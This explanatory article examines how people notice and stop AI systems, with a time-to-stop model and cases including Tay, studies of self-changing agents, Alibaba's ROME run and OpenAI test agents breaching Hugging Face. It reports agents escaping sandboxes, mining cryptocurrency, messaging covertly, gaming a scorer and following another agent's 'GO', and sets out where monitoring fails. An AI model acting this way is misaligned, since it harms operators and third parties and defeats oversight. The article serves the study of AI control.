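# Keeping AI systems under human control when they learn without supervision and are connected to the internet, the cloud and machines

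## What it takes to oversee and stop an AI system

Overseeing an AI system means knowing what it is doing as it does it, and being able to halt or correct it in time. Both are fairly easy when a program runs on one known computer, because someone can watch the output and switch the machine off if something goes wrong. But companies now connect AI systems to the internet, run them on rented computing power and let them operate machinery. Stopping such a system requires knowing how many copies are running, on whose computers, and with whose passwords. The people who notice a problem may even work for a different company from the people who can stop it, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

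### What there is to switch off

A *model* is a trained program. Models differ mostly in their *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts worked on, today's general-purpose models have billions or trillions of weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model.

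An *instance* is one running copy of a model. To start one, a computer reads the model's weights from a file in storage into the memory of specialised chips. A large provider may run thousands of instances from the same file. Ending an instance clears the memory but leaves the file in storage, so it can be used to start another.

An *AI agent* is a model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps. The software sends the model a description of the task, and the model returns text, such as a command or a web request. The software executes it and sends back the result, and this loop repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. Bengio and colleagues call such software "scaffolding". They distinguish models such as GPT-5 from systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

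Advice to simply pull the plug on an AI system doesn't specify what to shut off, and the system's parts may be in different places. Suppose a firm pays for an agent to process its invoices. The weights are stored on disks in a data centre that the AI developer owns or rents. The instances run on chips there, possibly in several buildings, and serve other customers too. The software that executes the actions may run elsewhere, on a machine the firm rents from a second provider or on an employee's laptop, and it connects to the model over the internet. The agent's *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that open the firm's mail, storage and bank accounts, are stored with that software. Anything the agent has already set up, such as a scheduled payment or a rented machine, is handled by the bank or cloud company and can continue without the AI.

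An agent's dependence on the developer's chips does give the developer one way to stop it. If the agent's software moved to another computer but the weights stayed behind, every further step would still need an answer from the developer's servers, which the developer could refuse to send. Nobody can block an agent this way if it runs on an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses a definition of an AI system that includes the databases it consults and certain kinds of prompts as well as the weights. This matters for stopping an agent because, if the agent keeps notes and a task list in a database, a new instance can use them to resume the work. Ending the old instance may then delay the work by only a few minutes.

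### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

In machine learning, *unsupervised* means that the system learns from examples that no person has labelled with correct answers. In ordinary speech, it means that nobody is watching. The two meanings have little to do with each other. A spam filter trained on messages that people labelled can run all night with no one watching, and a model that learned from raw text can work under a person who approves every action. Engineers also watch unsupervised training runs closely, if only because they are so expensive.

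*Pre-training*, the first stage in making a general-purpose model, uses most of the unlabelled data. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows, so the text needs no labels. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The procedure then adjusts the weights very slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. To predict well, the model must learn grammar, some chemistry, the conventions of computer code and much else. But the penalty depends only on the final probability. Nobody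 specifies which regularities the model should use, and the procedure doesn't record which ones it found.

*Reinforcement learning* usually comes later and works by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. For mathematics or code, the program can score an attempt by checking the answer. The score again covers only the result. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores throughout training, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which of the two the agent had learned. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at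 convincing the evaluators that an answer was right, without making the answers right more often. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

A developer has a trained model's weights, which are numbers, but no list of what the model can do. The model spreads each piece of information over many weights, and researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, so developers rely on tests to find out what it can do. A test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. These limits matter because people planning how to stop a system need some idea of what it could do before it stops.

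### Wiener's argument about speed

The worry predates all of this technology. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common and comforting belief that machines put out only what people put in, and that people can therefore intervene at any time. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed the record of past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had written it.

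Wiener granted that people could probably understand any machine sooner or later, but they might not do so until long after it had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. Human action works by feedback, he argued, so the power to intervene is worth little without the information needed to know when to use it. He compared the lack of this information to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may be sound but send back no sense of position, so that he cannot stand. If a machine works through its data faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He concluded that people who start a process they cannot interrupt had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

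One of Wiener's own examples slightly weakens the emphasis on speed. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner had plenty of time to switch off the factory, but no report reached him, so a faster switch would not have saved him. Speed and ignorance are separate problems, though speed makes ignorance much worse. Wiener's machines did not raise the problem of location, because the car, the factory and the checkers program each had one place where a person could intervene.

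### The steps of a stop

Stopping an AI system today takes six steps: notice that something is wrong, identify the system responsible, find where it is running, decide to stop it, act, and confirm that the system and everything it started have stopped.

When an agent misuses access that someone legitimately gave it, the misuse is hard to notice because each separate action may look like ordinary work. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, found that detection relies on tests before release and monitoring by the developers themselves, with limited checking by outsiders. Once misuse is noticed, identifying the agent is also hard, because a service's log typically records only which credential made a request. If the agent works under an employee's login, the log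 shows the employee. Finding the system then means tracing the software, the instances and the credentials, which three different companies can control.

Deciding to stop an AI system can take longer than any technical step. Shutting down an agent may also shut down the mail or payments that depend on it, and someone must have the authority to accept that. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in AI companies' published safety frameworks for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Making the decision beforehand can save time. For accidental failures, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic circuit-breakers, which he compares to trading halts on stock markets and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. He would not rely on them against a system that works against the response, and recommends deliberate escalation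 under human authority instead. Automatic circuit-breakers also stop useful work when there is a false alarm.

Acting may mean ending processes, cancelling credentials or cutting a connection. People tend to stop there. Gruetzemacher separates *containment*, which halts the incident, from *neutralisation*, which removes the threat, and argues that lifting containment before neutralisation brings back the original problem. A contained system might, for instance, have left dormant copies on other devices. He has global catastrophes in mind, but the distinction also applies in a small office, where an agent that has gone quiet because the network is down can resume when the network returns. Confirming that a system has stopped means checking each place it could have reached, including places where actions it started continue without it.

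### The time condition

These steps only help if they finish soon enough. Start the clock at the system's first unauthorised act. Let H be the time it needs to do serious harm, and E the time it needs to establish itself elsewhere, meaning that something keeps running which the planned stop will not reach. The stop succeeds if

notice + identify + find + decide + act + confirm < the smaller of H and E.

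The left-hand side is the *time to stop*. It includes confirmation because acting ends the harm only if the action reached everything. If it missed something, the staff learn this only while confirming, and then they have to go back to finding and acting, which adds to the time to stop.

Computer security has used a simpler version for decades. The security writer Winn Schwartau expressed it as P > D + R, meaning that the time a protective barrier provides must exceed the time needed for detection plus reaction. In his example of a jewellery shop, the alarm takes one second to go off and the police take two minutes to arrive. If the window glass gives no protection, P is zero and the robbers have 121 seconds. An article in Times Higher Education applies the formula to computer networks and treats this "exposure time" as the measure of risk. It recommends working on faster detection and reaction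 because nobody can measure protection well.

That recommendation also applies to AI, for an additional reason. H and E depend on what the model can do, and training does not produce a list of its abilities. They also depend on how people deploy it. Bengio and colleagues emphasize the processes a system touches, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it has permission to take. Unlike a customer service chatbot, an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to create new computing resources. A company can therefore lengthen E by withholding permissions, even when it cannot estimate the model's abilities. The inequality works better for comparing two arrangements of the same system, and no one should treat it as proof that a system is safe.

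### An invented example

Suppose a firm runs an invoice-processing model on a single server with no network connection. The program starts overwriting the only copy of the firm's customer records and would ruin them all in 45 minutes. A clerk notices blank entries after 10 minutes. It then takes three minutes to confirm that only this program can write to the records, one to walk to the right machine, five to get a manager's consent, one to cut the power and two to check that the server is off. The total is 22 minutes, and about half the records survive. Because the program can't establish itself elsewhere without a network, the only deadline is the 45 minutes it needs to ruin the records.

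Now suppose the firm replaces the server with a cloud agent that holds credentials for mail, file storage, a code repository and an account for renting computers. The agent starts making unauthorised changes and would take 90 minutes to cause serious harm. After 40 minutes, it has software running under an account the firm does not know about. The last column of the table shows the same agent when the firm has prepared. Alarms go off when the agent creates a new key or rents a machine, one register lists every credential and can cancel them all at once, and the managers have agreed in advance that an alarm triggers the cut.

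| Step (minutes) | Offline server | Cloud agent | Cloud agent, prepared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | 10 | 25 | 2 |
| Identify | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| Find | 1 | 30 | 2 |
| Decide | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Act | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Confirm | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| Time to stop | 22 | 140 | 20 |
| Time available | 45 | 40 | 40 |

The unprepared firm misses the 40-minute limit by a wide margin, and better alarms alone would not be enough. If it noticed the problem after two minutes instead of 25, it would still need 117 minutes. Working out which system is responsible and where it runs takes 50 minutes alone.

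The figure of 140 is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the number of places stays at four. Say the agent opens a further place at minute 40 and another every 20 minutes, and the staff need five minutes to close each one. When they begin to act, at minute 90, they face seven places. Two more appear while they work, so they finish at minute 135, after nine closures. Even this generously assumes that they learn of each new place the moment it opens. If the agent opened a new place every five minutes, they would never finish. Past a certain rate of spread, the time to stop has no finite value, and adding it up step by step wrongly suggests that it does.

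CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, has promoted a "1-10-60" rule as a target for trained teams: detect an intrusion within one minute, understand it within ten, and remove the intruder within an hour. A team that took the full hour would be too late to stop this invented agent. The prepared firm stops it with 20 minutes to spare, but only because E is 40 minutes. The firm would be too slow for an agent that needed ten minutes, and its remaining option would be to take away the agent's permission to rent machines.

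### Keeping the system in a box

Because an offline server is so easy to control, later writers proposed running any dangerous AI on an isolated computer and restricting what goes in and out. They were thinking of a hypothetical system far more intelligent than people, and the proposal is called *boxing* or *confinement*. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined one form of it in 2012, an "oracle" that only answers questions. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had already argued in 1993 that confinement could not work. He reasoned that if you were locked in a house and your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, you would sooner or later give them helpful advice that incidentally set you free. Like Wiener's argument, Vinge's depends on the machine being faster than people, but in Vinge's the machine uses the extra time to influence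 them.

Other research has focused on interrupting AI systems rather than confining them. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Armstrong proved that a broad class of learning agents can become indifferent to whether someone interrupts them. Critics pointed out that such an agent also has no reason to keep its off switch working, and might disable it by accident while doing another task.

People still disagree about whether a box would hold a superintelligent system, and Vinge's thought experiment does not settle the question. Present systems are hard to box for a more ordinary reason, which is that they need outside access to do their work. An invoice agent is of little use if it cannot reach the mail or the bank, so firms deliberately give it the credentials. A *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment that keeps a program from affecting anything outside it, remains common for testing, but in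 everyday operation the firm has usually given up some of that isolation before anything goes wrong.

### When control counts as lost

Somani and colleagues define loss of control as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with consequences that are "unintended and potentially catastrophic". By this definition, control is lost when the arrangements people had for constraining the system fail. This can happen without any hostile aim on the system's part, and the failure can be temporary.

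Other definitions set different thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* requires that a system diverge from its authorised constraints and that the human operator be "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted outcomes. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for systems outside anyone's control where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The invented cloud agent would not meet that strict definition, since the firm regains control within an afternoon. It might meet the Institute's for an hour or two. Under RAND's definition, oversight plainly fails, but it is debatable whether a few ruined accounts could ever have led to a catastrophe.

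RAND's definition is the most useful of the three for studying how people stop AI systems, because it focuses on the oversight that failed and can apply while an incident is still small. Gruetzemacher adopts the strict definition because it suits planning for the worst case, but it applies only after most of the chances to stop the system have passed. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on one definition and on criteria for detecting cases that meet it. Without that agreement, two companies looking at the same agent could disagree about whether there is an emergency, and the time they spend disagreeing would count towards the time to stop.

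## Systems that go on learning: Tay, self-changing agents and the ROME training run

Developers learn what an AI system is likely to do by testing it, so any plan for stopping the system is based on the version they tested. Some systems keep changing after the test by adjusting their weights, saving notes from earlier jobs or writing themselves new tools. Their behaviour can drift a long way without anyone intending it.

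### Tay, 2016

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. It imitated a 19-year-old American woman, and its developers wanted it to learn from the people who talked to it. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" from Tay's website. Microsoft had some grounds for confidence, because Xiaoice, a similar chatbot it ran in China, had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident.

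Some Twitter users began sending Tay racist and sexist messages. Within hours the account was parroting them, and eventually it produced its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. People could notice this without special tools because Tay posted in public, and reporters were soon writing about it. Microsoft's staff started deleting offensive posts, then suspended the account about 16 hours after the launch. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 times, or about 100 times a minute, which was too fast for people deleting posts one at a time to keep up.

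It's unclear how much of this was learning. Tay would repeat a phrase if a user told it to, which produced many of its worst posts. Outsiders don't know whether Microsoft built that feature in or Tay learned it. But repetition on command doesn't explain the offensive answers Tay gave to plain questions, including one that denied the Holocaust. Either way, Xiaoice's clean record with users in China was a poor predictor of how Tay would behave on Twitter.

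Switching Tay off was easy, for reasons unrelated to how it learned. Microsoft alone owned the program and controlled the single account through which it acted. Tay could post messages and caption photos, but it could not rent a computer or start anything that would keep running without it. Because Tay could not establish itself elsewhere, Microsoft never had to search for it and only needed to switch it off before it did harm. Microsoft acted too late to do that, because the posts themselves were the harm.

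A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. Tay soon got stuck in a loop, posting several times a second that someone was too fast and should take a rest. The posts appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took Tay down again and made the account private. The first shutdown had left the program and the account working, so one staff mistake was enough to restart Tay.

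### Agents that rewrite themselves

Tay had strangers trying to spoil it. Later researchers have looked at agents that change while they do ordinary work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, treat such an agent as four parts: the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the order in which its steps run. Write θ for the four together. After task number i, an update rule f produces the next version of the agent from the current version, the record of what it did (τ) and the feedback it received (r):

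θ(i+1) = f(θ(i), τ(i), r(i))

The designer writes f, but the records and the feedback come from use, so after a hundred tasks the agent has a θ that the designer did not choose.

Some of the systems the researchers tested changed the model itself by inventing practice problems and training on their own attempts to solve them. All of these models were less safe afterwards. When the researchers ran one such method for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps, it declined gradually. Another system learned to operate a desktop computer by practising on tasks it had recently failed. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before training, but no longer did either afterwards.

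Changing only the memory also had a large effect. Shao and colleagues took a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it work through a standard set of software bugs three times. After each round, the agent wrote down which strategies had worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful software with and without these notes, keeping the model's weights the same. Without the notes, it refused 99.4 per cent of the requests and fulfilled 0.6 per cent. With them, it refused 54.4 per cent, fulfilled 20.6 per cent and did neither for the remaining quarter. This comparison can't show whether the advice in the notes caused the change or whether any long text about coding placed before the request would have had the same effect.

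They also simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed steady until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. That single transaction led it to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings.

To test whether stronger models resist this, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a made-up history in which a shortcut had worked. In one, a medical agent whose past advice to relax had earned good feedback told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that took the shortcut in more than 60 per cent of cases, and no model took it when run without memory. Because the researchers made up the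 histories, the 60 per cent figure measures how easily a misleading history steers a model but not how often such histories arise.

The problems with tools arose when agents reused them. The agent did a harmless task, for which it could write a small program, and then a similar task where security mattered. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the agents did the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average, from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, so its score may be biased. In a separate example, an agent wrote a program that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the program on medical records and left in the ages and postal codes, which someone could use to identify the patients.

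In the workflow experiment, an automatic procedure spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's steps to make it better at programming. The resulting workflow looked harmless. The agent made three separate attempts and combined them into one answer. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, and when the request was for something harmful, the more detailed answers tended to be more harmful.

Shao and colleagues tried simple fixes. They told the coding agent to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself, and the combining step to pay attention to safety.

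| Part that changed | Harmful requests | Before | After | With the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In both cases the repair restored about a quarter of the lost refusals. Later safety training raised the share of safe answers from one of the models that had trained itself from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

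Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so some of the failures in a before-and-after comparison may be due to chance. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing each self-changing agent with a twin that never changes. The agents act as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including mail, calendars, health records and finances. Each of 48 sequences starts with five ordinary tasks, during which the self-changing agent may rewrite its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switch off the rewriting and give both agents five safety tests. For instance, an agent might learn to gather everything relevant before a medical appointment, and later receive a request from the user's employer that involves the same records.

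The self-changing agents failed 43.9 per cent of the final tests and their twins failed none, but the procedure had picked tests that the twins passed. Over all the candidate tests, the self-changing agents failed 1,105 out of 3,435 (32 per cent) and the twins failed 833 (24 per cent). This difference of eight percentage points is the fairer figure, though it too comes from a search that kept rewording tasks to bring out such failures. Self-modification therefore made these agents moderately less safe under conditions designed to reveal the problem. It also made them complete more tasks in all but one of the comparisons, so companies have a reason to want it.

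Feedback can also reward dishonesty. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters review of more than 200 documents, describes a simulated tender in which agents bid for customers' contracts. Researchers at Beihang University and elsewhere let the agents learn from earlier rounds before bidding again. Nobody told the agents to lie, but deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for the three Chinese models in the test as they learned what sort of bid wins. The American models gave similar results.

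### Why a safety test expires

Das and colleagues define an agent's safety as the average share of tasks in which it follows the safety rule for that task, written S(A₀) before any changes and S(Aₖ) after k changes. A sound test before release estimates S(A₀), but customers are using Aₖ. The result still describes A₀, but at some point it stops being evidence about the system in use, and the test certificate doesn't show when.

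Aₖ also differs from one customer to the next. If 10,000 customers each use the same agent for a month, the result is 10,000 slightly different agents, each with its own memory, and the developer has tested none of them. A fault that one customer reports may be absent from every other copy, so the developer can rerun the original test on its own clean copy, get a good result, and wrongly conclude that the customer is mistaken.

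The obvious answer is to retest the agent. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) provides a method, which is to keep the underlying model fixed, let the agent build up experience on harmless tasks, and run the same safety benchmarks before and after. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes tests of memory and tool changes in a general assessment of AI risks, so evaluators have begun to look for the problem. Deciding how often to retest is harder. The refund agent went wrong between two tests only ten rounds apart. Retesting whenever the agent saves something new makes more sense than retesting on fixed dates, but an agent that saves something after every job would then need a full test each time.

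Checking what the agent saves takes less work. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines agents that do a job successfully but unsafely and then store the method as a skill. It argues for safeguards at every stage from writing the skill to reusing it. These would catch an unsafe method but would do less about the customer-data program, which was fine for the job it was written for. Das and colleagues propose monitoring the reasoning that agents write out before they act, and report that this reduced unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. This monitoring has the advantage that it checks the agent as it is now.

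### Fixed weights and rollback

Most companies that deploy large models keep the weights fixed between releases, which is a good reply to much of this worry. A model with fixed weights is a file that the developer can number, test and replace with the previous version if it causes problems. Many people who build agents can't change the weights at all, because the model runs on its developer's servers. Das and colleagues give this as one reason why agents that improve themselves so often do it through memory, instructions and tools.

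The damage in the memory experiments is reversible, at least in principle, because the model's weights are fixed. Deleting the notes returns the coding agent to its original state, in which it refused 99.4 per cent of harmful requests. An old copy of the weights matters even more for a model that has retrained itself, because restoring it brings back the original level of safety, which the extra safety training failed to do.

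But rolling back the weights doesn't change the memory. If a company reinstalls last month's model and leaves the notes, instructions and tools in place, the old model reads the same bad advice. The company also needs dated copies of those, and it has to know which copy to restore. Suppose the owner of the refund agent saves a copy every ten rounds. Restoring a copy won't recover refunds already paid, but it can undo the change in the agent. If a test at round 60 catches the change, the owner restores the copy from round 50 and loses ten rounds of experience. If nobody notices until round 100, the owner either loses fifty rounds of experience, much of it useful, or searches the memory for the entry that caused the trouble.

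A developer may also train its next model on records of how people use its agents. What the agents learned in use then moves from notes, which a person can read and delete, into the weights, where researchers often can't trace it. The developer can still return to the earlier version, but only by losing the new version's other improvements. Customers would then be running the older model with memories and tools built up under the newer one, a combination nobody has tested. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish a correction but can't make anyone install it.

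Despite these objections, rollback still seems to work, at least for a company that counts the memory, instructions and tools as part of the version and saves them together.

### The ROME training run

A model's weights change throughout training, and the model may be acting on real computers at the same time. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes such a case in explaining how the team built ROME, an agent for programming and similar work. ROME learned partly by reinforcement learning. Copies of the model attempted tasks by running commands in sandboxes, and they received updated weights after each round of scoring. The sandbox software could run tens of thousands of environments at once and had rules limiting each one's network access.

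Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first took this for an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals in more than one training run. When the team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic.

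In the most serious instance, the agent set up a remote-access connection from an Alibaba cloud machine to an outside computer. It also mined cryptocurrency with some of the processors meant for training. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

The team had all the information it needed to explain this, but in two places. The firewall recorded that a training server was sending forbidden traffic, but couldn't show that an AI agent was responsible. The training logs recorded what the agent did, among a huge number of other attempts, and the team had no particular reason to search them for mining until the alarm. The training curves, which engineers normally watch, gave no warning because they track the model's score, and a model can score well while misusing a server. Of the six steps in stopping a system, the team seems to have had the most trouble with the second,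 identifying what was responsible.

The team published no dates or durations for the incident, and no estimate of the money involved. The Straits Times reports that security systems detected and stopped the activity, and that there was no evidence that the agent had established itself on the outside computer or spread further. The violations recurred across several runs, so the first intervention can't have dealt with the cause. The account also rests on the team's reading of its own logs. When Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the story to a wider public, neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to its requests for comment. The headline overstates the evidence, which shows a connection to an outside machine but not a working copy of the model there.

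Rollback would have been awkward here too. A training team can normally restore earlier saved weights, but it must choose ones from before the trouble began, and it can't tell when that was if the behaviour comes and goes with no clear pattern.

### How reward can strengthen behaviour nobody chose

The simplest way is reward hacking, which can happen when a programming test accepts some wrong answers. *Let It Flow* treats this as a serious practical problem. ROME's builders filtered their training examples with simple rules, a second AI model as judge, a rerun of the agent's actions and spot checks by human experts, partly to stop the agent from learning to exploit the scoring. In September 2026 DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, disclosed similar problems. According to The Straits Times, agents in its training system had looked for answers through unintended channels and tried to forge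 user requests, and the company tightened their access.

A correct score can also strengthen unwanted behaviour, because it applies to the whole attempt. In the basic form of the method, the procedure subtracts the average score b from the attempt's score R and makes every action in that attempt more or less likely in proportion to R − b, regardless of which actions mattered.

Say an agent makes 100 attempts at a task and half succeed, so R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and b is 0.5. In ten attempts the agent also contacts an outside computer, which has no bearing on the task. If five of those ten succeed, the pushes cancel out: 5 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 0. But eight might succeed, because attempts in which the agent runs a lot of code are both more likely to succeed and more likely to include such contact. The total is then 8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3, and training makes the useless contact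 more frequent. With enough varied attempts, the procedure can correct much of this by itself. ROME's trainers used a refined version that assigns credit to meaningful stretches of an attempt, which should help, although a stretch can still contain something irrelevant.

It is unclear whether training strengthened this behaviour in ROME. The team calls the mining and the outside connection "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" usually describes a step that helps towards a goal, but the team's account doesn't show that mining helped ROME with anything. If training had been strengthening the behaviour, it should also have become more common over time, but the team saw no clear pattern. The published facts fit a more ordinary explanation at least as well. The model had some tendency to do these things, perhaps from the enormous amount of code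 and text it had learned from, and training didn't discourage them because the score covered only the task. The difference matters little to the people running the servers, but it matters to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Correcting the score would fix the problem if training had strengthened the behaviour, but might not if the model already had the tendency.

According to Axios, the team both tightened the restrictions on the model and changed its training. For the training, it reviewed all its logs, sorted the unsafe behaviour into categories, and built tasks containing similar temptations, such as a code-editing job in which changing a protected system file would be a convenient shortcut. It paired these with examples of the job done safely. This gives the model a penalty or a better example for each kind of misbehaviour the team knew about. The team knew about this misbehaviour because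 some of it had tripped a firewall. If a bad habit had stayed inside the sandbox, the team might have had no reason to look for it.

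## OpenAI's test agents and the intrusion at Hugging Face

A firewall alarm warned Alibaba's team about ROME. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had several warnings about its own agents, and at least twice its staff saw what the agents were doing, but the agents continued for weeks. Between 11 and 13 July some of them, which OpenAI had placed in sandboxes to keep them off the internet, gained unauthorised access to part of Hugging Face's internal systems and copied private data and credentials.

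The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Developers run such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each in its own sandbox with no approved way to contact the others. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well in groups. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the most the models could do.

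### Notes between agents

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file that its task should have included. OpenAI ran an internal store of software packages for agents to install, and the agent left a note there asking whether anyone else had the file. All the agents shared one login for the store, so the agent didn't have to break in. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the store as a message board.

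By 26 May agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around then, two weeks after the first note, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled a security incident in early July still did not know about the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report.

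On 27 June, 46 days after the first note, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and found that its agents were using the package store as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

OpenAI's staff had by then completed the first three of the six steps in stopping a system, but they failed at the fourth, the decision. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but tracing the alert to ExploitGym may have reassured staff, because a hacking test is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking. They should have asked why agents in separate sandboxes were writing to each other.

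There may have been other signs. On 24 July, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported for Reuters that, according to unnamed sources, an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about getting free of OpenAI's constraints. One source also said that earlier tests had ended with monitoring systems disconnected. The reporters could not establish whether the notes or the tests were connected with the July intrusion. OpenAI said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not respond when asked what they were.

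### The outage and the return of the board

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the package store, and it stopped working. Staff repairing it found an unauthorised administrator account and opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July (all times are UTC). They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July. This erased the message board as a side effect.

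At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. Anyone checking the repair could have taken this as confirmation that it worked, but it was also a sign that something was still trying to get out. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt store went online. By 16:01 that day, 63 hours after the store went online, they were leaving each other messages again by a different method.

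The clean-up had removed a login, some known flaws and the old messages, but it had not changed the model. According to the technical report, the agents that restarted the board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that unauthorised communication overall stayed about level, but the serious kind, in which agents shared data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit began as a by-product of training agents to work in teams, which is a legitimate skill.

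This is the rollback problem in reverse: OpenAI deleted the notes but kept a model that was inclined to write new ones.

### Why the agents kept going

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had solved. Some of these 198 may be impossible. They made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could not find a solution looked for another way to pass, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to end up on the board.

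The agents soon worked out the answers by an unintended route. But they had read the published description of the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they tried to learn how to fool it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents hoped to find records there showing how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how the agents had obtained their answers, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the ones they already had.

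Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or wrong, and then joined in. OpenAI quotes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another agent posted "GO" on the board, which the first agent took as authorisation. A few declined and left, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI had no control over whether an agent joined the attack, and did not know at the time that the agents were making that choice.

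### How the intrusion ended

The first confirmed leak of internal data from Hugging Face came at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. That afternoon the agents began running their own commands there, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July.

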